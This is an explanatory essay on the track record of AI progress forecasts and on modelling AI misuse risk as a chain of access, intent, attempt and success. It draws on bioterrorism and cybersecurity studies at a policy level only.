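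The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made predictions and tried to persuade one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, has scored their predictions on the 38 of the 172 questions that had clear answers by mid-2025.

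The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that models did much better than expected on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible. Across the four outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened and experts 24.6 per cent. The four mistakes were not independent, because all four results came from better language models.

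The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted and a sixtieth of what experts had predicted.

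Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a weapon, that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend. The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a good record of forecasting benchmark results gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

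The forecasts in a survey about 2025 came closer. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected them from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
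| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
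| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect, but some respondents made theirs after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was still open. o3 scored 24 per cent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this already exceeded the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher numbers.

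Respondents also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings at 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those answers is 0.26, no better than answering 50 per cent each time. OpenAI raises a rating when it can't rule out a capability, so a higher rating doesn't prove that the capability exists.

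### Experts who keep updating

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after that forecast.

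According to a reader's comment on that article, the set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so the number solved by any AI system rose from three to five. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12 and 62 per cent. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a score of 53 per cent by the end of 2025, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was luck.

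In spring 2026 the panel predicted time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure for software tasks at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. More than four fifths of the expected increase had occurred with over seven months of the year left.

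Early results like these tend to make forecasters look as if they underestimated progress, because an event expected by 2030 can happen in any year before then, but nobody can say it has failed to happen until 2030 is over. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 such events a 50 per cent chance, and exactly half of them will happen by the deadline. After a year, perhaps ten have happened and all ten look like underestimates, but the 50 that won't happen can't yet be counted as overestimates. The olympiad question has this problem because participants had to name the year of the first gold medal. However, forecasters also underestimated most benchmark scores when predicting them for a fixed date, which avoids the problem.

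Panels also need careful wording when an outcome has no agreed definition. One solution is to ask members what the panel will say in a future year. But if every member predicts that 20 per cent of the panel will call progress rapid, they have not given rapid progress a 20 per cent chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first LEAP report because of a mix-up over such a question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

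The longest-range forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. The combined answer was a 50 per cent chance by 2047. A similar survey one year before had put the date 13 years later, so the estimate is too unstable to be a good basis for planning.

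Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that a leading 2020 forecast of AGI was wrong even though its premises held up. The researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how fast the supply was growing, and arrived at a date around the 2050s. The article calls this about twenty years too late, but it is comparing her forecast with newer ones, since nobody has built AGI by the definitions these forecasters use. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert still gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That forecast used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

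### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) by comparing the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. If a change that takes six months in the scenario really takes twelve, the pace is 50 per cent. They put the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent, and an update in July 2026 raised this to about 75 per cent.

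A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent instead of 65, but seven of them are about computing power, so the two men averaged within categories first. Accuracy varied widely between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

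Most of the predictions without numbers did well, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive in chosen examples but unreliable in practice. The scenario overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that AI doubled their coding output, but people's impressions of their own speed are weaker evidence than a trial. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, although they published every prediction and result for others to check.

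Progress at 65 or 75 per cent of the scenario's pace could lead to very different outcomes. If progress continued at 65 per cent, the scenario's jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, but nothing in the 2025 record tests whether such a jump will happen.

### Two benchmarks that started near zero

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI introduced its hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised set of 43. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

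The two scores are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so some correct answers may have counted as wrong in 2025, but that can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, had expected the best score on the whole benchmark to reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

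Forecasters can easily make this kind of mistake when benchmark scores are low. Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical problem double every month. A score of 5 per cent becomes 46 per cent after four months and 93 per cent after eight. A forecaster who sees the score rise from 5 to about 10 per cent in the first month, and expects another 5 points each month, will predict only 45 per cent after eight months.

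ARC-AGI-3 instead requires a model to play unfamiliar games without instructions and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. In March 2026 the best score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September. All three figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because the second harness relied on features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game. A prediction that AI would reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026 would therefore have come true in September on one harness but not the other. The foundation also said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

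### Forecasts that came too soon

Company leaders have often predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Musk's prediction mostly false and Amodei's false in the relevant sense. It also quotes predictions that an AI agent would replace half of all office jobs within six months, and that AI would score 75 per cent on a hard exam called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, though the best score was 37 per cent.

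Most of the predictions about 2025 in the collection overestimated progress, which seems to contradict the tournaments. A likely reason, according to its author, is that people who expect a lot from the next year are more likely to make striking predictions about it. A tournament also includes people who expect little. Some of the sceptics in the collection were right, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, who predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would do more than four tasks on a list of ten difficult ones.

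Many of these forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change but not its timing. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had written over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, fourteen months after Amodei's prediction. That figure covers only one company. The State of AI Report found the same pattern among its own incorrect predictions. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade conflict between the United States and China within a year. This had not happened by 2019, but it had by 2022.

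Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. That range would have fit Amodei's prediction about code, at least at Anthropic. But the rule is based on eighteen months of unusually fast progress. Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away, and Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true.

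Some predictions are still open. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Nobody can show that it was wrong until the end of 2027, and even then people will disagree about what counts as "almost".

### Which capabilities arrived early?

Most of the capabilities that arrived earlier than forecast involve tasks whose results a computer can easily check. It can check a mathematical answer, run a program against tests or recognise the hidden string in a hacking exercise. Developers can use the same kind of check to train a model, by letting it make millions of attempts and rewarding those that succeed. In these areas, assuming that a possible capability would arrive soon has been more accurate than experts' cautious forecasts.

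AI has since moved beyond mathematical exercises with known answers. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The first LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a median probability of 60 per cent that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The most optimistic quarter gave 81 per cent and the least optimistic quarter gave 30 per cent, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes.

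In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof, and the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication. If the proof is correct, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

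Forecasting is a harder case because the answer to a question about world events may take months to arrive. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks this was probably true at the time but that AI systems are now close. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers avoid this wait by using past events. They give a system only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, and try again with different instructions.

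Physical technology has more often fallen short of forecasts. Examples include the predictions about hydrogen, carbon capture, undersea colonies and self-driving Teslas. A failed experiment with a factory or a car costs far more than a failed attempt at a proof, so developers can make fewer attempts. The evidence about robots is thin because most questions in the scored surveys were about software. But physical technology isn't always late. By 2020, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix, although that was a long way from a car that can drive itself anywhere.

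AI systems can also do a task some of the time before they can do it reliably. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80 per cent success but at 16 hours or more for 50 per cent. If both horizons double every four months, roughly the pace that several groups measured in 2026, the 80 per cent horizon trails the 50 per cent horizon by more than nine months. A business that needs 99 per cent success would have to wait longer still. The claim that AI can do a task may therefore be true for a researcher who can discard the failures well before it is true for a hospital.

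The record on economic use is mixed. Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Had they started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, even those who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion, and actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. By the end of 2025, 5.7 per cent of work tasks were done with AI help, which was more than most LEAP members expected. Their forecast was 4 per cent.

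People who predicted that AI would quickly replace workers did much worse. Todd notes that AI has not had large effects on employment and GDP, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. A company can buy an AI service in a few minutes but may take years to reorganise its work around one, so revenue is a poor guide to how much the economy has changed. Sales and adoption have grown faster than forecast, while the replacement of whole jobs has been slower than predicted by those who expected it soon. It is therefore too broad to say that benchmarks advance quickly and economic use doesn't.

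### Are benchmarks a fair sample?

Critics can object that the way people choose benchmarks makes AI progress look faster than it is. Researchers rarely design tests on which they expect no progress for twenty years, because a benchmark is useful to them only if models will improve on it. They also prefer tasks with clear answers that a computer can mark. Developers concentrate on the most popular tests, because a high score helps to sell a model.

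Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench give quick feedback and mostly come one at a time, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A model that beats human experts on RE-Bench may still be unable to run a research project, which is a serious objection to treating benchmark scores as a measure of AI in general.

The objection is less of an excuse for the forecasters. They knew which benchmark they were predicting and could have allowed for developers aiming at it. Some did, and this led them to expect too much on SWE-bench Verified. The outcome that surprised forecasters most was on the mathematics olympiad, which has been a contest for school students since 1959 and was not designed for AI.

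A faulty benchmark can also make progress look slower than it is. In early 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the set, so a model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent. The median forecast of 88 per cent for 2025 may have been too high mainly because the test was faulty. But the audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would have raised their scores, so it is hard to say how good the forecast was.

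## From an available capability to an act of misuse

A released AI capability leads to deliberate harm only if someone with access to it wants to cause harm, makes an attempt and succeeds. The expected number of harmful events in a year is the number of people with access, multiplied by the share of them who want to cause harm, the share of those who make an attempt that year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying this number by the harm per success gives the expected harm for the year.

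### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Link | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 people |
| Share with intent | 1 in 100,000 | 10 people |
| Share of those who make an attempt in a given year | 20% | 2 attempts a year |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 0.1 successes a year |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $1 million a year |

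Suppose attackers make an average of two attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, for an average of 0.1 successes a year. The number of attempts varies from year to year, and if the attackers act independently, the chance of a year without a success is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 per cent. The chance of at least one is therefore 9.5 per cent. If a better model raises the chance of success per attempt to 50 per cent, the average rises to one success a year and the chance of at least one rises to 63 per cent. The expected harm is ten times as high, but the chance of at least one success is less than seven times as high, because more years have several successes.

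Raising the success rate further could at most double the average, since the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Other links have more room to grow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, meaning the help that AI gives an attacker. Efficacy uplift makes an attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets attackers launch more attacks, and target uplift lets them attack richer or better defended victims. If the success rate, the number of attacks and the harm per success each tripled because of AI, the expected harm would be 27 times as high.

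AI affects access through prices and open-weight models. Its effect on intent is less direct, but more people may attempt a crime if it becomes easier. Righetti (2025) points out in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 per cent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and 20 per cent. If the better model in the example also raised the share who make an attempt from 20 to 40 per cent, the average would be two successes a year and the chance of at least one would be 86 per cent. A forecaster who changes only the success rate would leave out these extra attempts.

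### Where the chain can be interrupted

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this process the Misuse Chain. Developers, companies and governments can interrupt it by limiting capabilities before the misuse, reducing the harm it causes, or responding afterwards, for example with prosecution.

An attacker needs many capabilities that have nothing to do with AI. In 2021 two researchers altered a drug-discovery program so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, the program, running on an old laptop, had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. To harm anyone with one of these molecules, an attacker would still have to make and spread it. Anderljung and Hazell think that controls on chemical suppliers and ingredients probably matter even more in this case than controls on the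 software.

Misuse can also be prevented at later steps. American law limits a cardholder's liability for credit-card fraud to $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in preventing fraud. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to submit 1,001 comments to a public consultation in Idaho, and then told the authorities. Partly in response, the federal government's comment website added tests to check that commenters are human.

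Controls on capabilities tend to be blunt because a developer knows little about how people will use an answer. A question about how to break into a network may come from a criminal or from the network's own security staff. Almost any restriction therefore prevents some legitimate use as well as misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

When few people intend harm, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a filter in the worked example blocks 90 per cent of the people with intent and 1 per cent of everyone else. It stops nine potential attackers and about 10,000 legitimate users. If each person uses the system once, then by Anderljung and Hazell's formula the filter is worth having only if a typical misuse does at least 1,100 times as much harm as a typical legitimate use does good. A filter that blocks insulting pictures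 might fail that test, but one that blocks help with starting an epidemic would pass easily. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that limiting capabilities is justified when later defences are too weak, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to limit them.

### Is there always someone who wants to?

People who argue that misuse will happen because it is possible often take intent for granted, since among billions of people somebody will want to do almost anything. Bostrom gives a careful version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn could also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

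Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point obtain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups before they act, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

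Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common household materials. He thinks hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or as part of a plan for extortion. However self-defeating an action is, he expects "some residual fraction of humans who would choose to take that action". He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

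The size of that fraction matters a great deal. The world has about six billion adults. If one in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it, that is 600 people. If doing it takes skills that only 100,000 people have, and they are no more violent than anyone else, the expected number who both could and would do it is 0.01. If the fraction is instead one in 100 billion, probably nobody would do it, even if everyone had the means.

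Bostrom says his conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers", but it also depends on his assumption that a randomly chosen person has a small but "appreciable" chance of wanting such destruction. That assumption about people needs evidence. He recognises that access matters, and looks at the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the people with the power to act. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

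Misuse does not always require unusual motives. Bostrom describes a second kind of vulnerability, in which ordinary governments would have strong reasons to attack because whoever struck first would win. On a smaller scale, crime for profit also has an ordinary motive. Many people want money, so the rarity of harmful intent protects the world much less from online fraud than from mass killing.

Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has collected evidence on the rarest kind of intent, the wish to cause an epidemic. From case studies, he estimates that in two cases over about thirty years, a science graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been within reach. His central estimate is that each year about one in 33 million people with a science or engineering degree makes a serious attempt, as does about one in three million people with a doctorate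 in laboratory biology. Both figures could be ten times too high or too low. For comparison, the United States has five to eight homicides a year for every 100,000 people.

The public record probably omits attempts that the police foiled or the attackers abandoned. Public reports suggest about one incident involving the poison ricin every three years in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intent also rises and falls over time. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so an average over several decades may be a poor guide to the next few years.

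Skill and intent may also be correlated. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was an anthrax researcher. If experts are more likely than others to think of an attack or to believe they could carry it out, multiplying the average rate of intent by the average level of skill will understate the risk.

### Software flaws that nobody exploits

Cybersecurity has better data on this question because researchers can count the opportunities as well as the attacks. Publicly disclosed software flaws receive identification numbers, and security companies watch for attacks that exploit these flaws. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service, uses such data to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. In a 2020 paper, Jay Jacobs and colleagues, who helped develop the system, reported evidence of attacks on about 5.5 per cent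 of flaws published from 2009 to 2018. In a larger data set they used in 2023, the figure was about 6 per cent.

More recently, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, counted 768 flaws first reported as exploited in 2024 and 884 in 2025. About 40,000 new flaws were published in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, so each year had roughly two newly exploited flaws for every hundred newly published ones. Some of the exploited flaws had been published in earlier years, and VulnCheck's method differs from that of Jacobs and colleagues, so the drop from 6 to 2 per hundred does not mean that exploitation became rarer. But the figures show no sign that AI had raised the proportion by the end of 2025.

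Attackers may be getting faster. In VulnCheck's data for 2025, about 29 per cent of newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 24 per cent a year earlier. AI is only one possible reason, and these figures predate the 2026 models that write working exploits in large numbers. With those models, an attacker who once had time to develop exploits for only a few flaws can try many more.

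Even so, an attacker needs a victim who runs the flawed software and has not patched it, and one good exploit may make the rest unnecessary. Damage can be widespread even when the exploitation rate is low, because attackers can use a single flaw to enter thousands of networks. Forecasting the damage therefore requires counting victims as well as flaws.

### Skills that are hard to write down

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that past weapons programmes depended on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practising and working together and cannot fully write down. When the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant had written procedures but still needed years of work and help from people with experience elsewhere. Secrecy made such problems worse, because scientists who were not allowed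 to talk to one another could not pass on what they knew.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and it wanted to kill large numbers of people. It failed several times to make biological weapons, perhaps in part because its equipment was not sterile, and its attempts to spread them also failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The case supports Ouagrham-Gormley's view that biological weapons were difficult. But it shows that a determined group may switch to another weapon, so a low estimate for one method doesn't apply to all of them.

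An AI system might supply some of the missing know-how by answering questions as a supervisor would. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus to carry genes, and it is not known to cause disease. All the participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

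Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. In the invented example, multiplying the 5 per cent success rate by 0.24 would reduce the chance of at least one event in a year from 9.5 to about 2.4 per cent, and multiplying by 2.62 would raise that chance to about 23 per cent.

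The trial was too small to answer the question because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

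The trial gives mixed support to the idea that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests that watching someone work conveys things that text does not. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected novices to find hard for lack of a teacher. The models also failed at work that requires no manual skill, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and ingredients. Newer models may make this error less often.

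The trial provides only limited evidence about real attacks. Participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or hide from the police, all of which would make a real attack harder. But they had only eight weeks of four-hour sessions and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could spend much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

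### What experts expected

Seventy-seven superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists predicted the outcome of the trial before they saw the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The group overestimated how much AI would help a beginner with laboratory work, whereas forecasters in other surveys had underestimated how well AI would do on written tests.

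The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) shows why the difference matters. The institute asked 46 experts for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median answer was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, according to tests by the institute and SecureBio.

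The risk may not have risen fivefold, even though o3 had passed the test. The model was one of those available in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where AI made no detectable difference to the core result. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group after o3 had passed the test and also found a median of 0.3 per cent for a similar event in 2028. The two groups may simply have had different views, or the first group may have overestimated how much success on a written test would change the risk.

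After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The group's median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When they imagined a future trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median rose to 0.7 per cent. So they expected a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, presumably because other steps would still stop most attackers. These estimates cover accidental releases as well as misuse.

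The experts in the 2025 study thought that safeguards at later steps could make up for the loss of earlier ones. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year. Even with that ability, the estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell DNA to screen customers and orders.

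### A model of the whole chain

Righetti's model multiplies six quantities to estimate the risk that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He drew on case studies, surveys and interviews to estimate each.

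In the model, the chance of such an epidemic without further help from AI is 0.15 per cent a year (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4 per cent). Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus such as influenza, and also helps attackers with planning. The chance rises to about 1 per cent a year (range 0.15 to 13 per cent), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave a similar median increase, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

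AI could also change who the likely attackers are. In the model, with Righetti's central values, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for about 70 per cent of expected attacks without further AI help. Once AI raises graduates' success rate, graduates account for more than 60 per cent, because they outnumber the doctorate holders by more than a hundred to one. Safeguards focused on professional laboratories would then miss most of the danger.

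Few people would persist with such a project for long, which limits the effect. Righetti estimates that of those who put at least a month into one, about a third would continue for three months and only 8 per cent for a year. An AI system that shortens the work from five years to two would therefore help almost nobody, while one that shortens it from a year to two months could help many more.

The weakest estimate is the share of people who would attempt misuse. Righetti's range covers a factor of about a hundred in each group of people, and no laboratory trial can narrow it. A tenfold error in this estimate would be larger than the whole estimated effect of AI, which is about sevenfold. Much of that error cancels out when the model is used to compare the world with and without a capability, so the model is more useful for that comparison than for estimating the level of risk.

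### Two opposite mistakes

A forecaster who ignores a link treats it as certain, and the less likely the link is, the larger the mistake. In the invented example, forgetting that only 20 per cent of people with intent make an attempt would make the expected number of events five times too high, and forgetting intent would make it 100,000 times too high. People who warn that "millions of people now have access to" some dangerous ability often make the second mistake, because the number of people with access is a poor guide to the number of events without an estimate of how many of them want to misuse it.

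The opposite mistake is to divide an event into many steps, give each a cautious probability and multiply them. Ten steps at 70 per cent each give less than 3 per cent overall, but ten at 95 per cent give 60 per cent. A small bias at every step can therefore make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is the American statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50 per cent each, the stages gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance, but he won the nomination the following year.

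Yudkowsky blames three habits. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. They don't ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, although a candidate who has survived four stages, for example, is probably stronger than he looked at the start. They also overlook other routes to the same result. If an attacker has five independent routes, each with a 2.8 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 13 per cent.

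The second problem arose in Righetti's model. Someone who can make a virus is probably more capable and persistent than most people, and so more likely to overcome the practical obstacles too. After reviewers of an early draft pointed this out, Righetti raised his estimates for the practical steps. He could not calculate the size of the increase from data, so it remains a judgement.

Multiplying probabilities is still valid, because an attack requires an attacker and a forecast has to account for that. Forecasters can address these problems by making each probability conditional on the earlier steps, adding up the separate routes, and comparing the result with how often similar events have happened. This comparison is weak for very rare events, because thirty years without an epidemic of this kind are likely whether the risk is 0.15 or 1 per cent a year.

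### Harm without a malicious user

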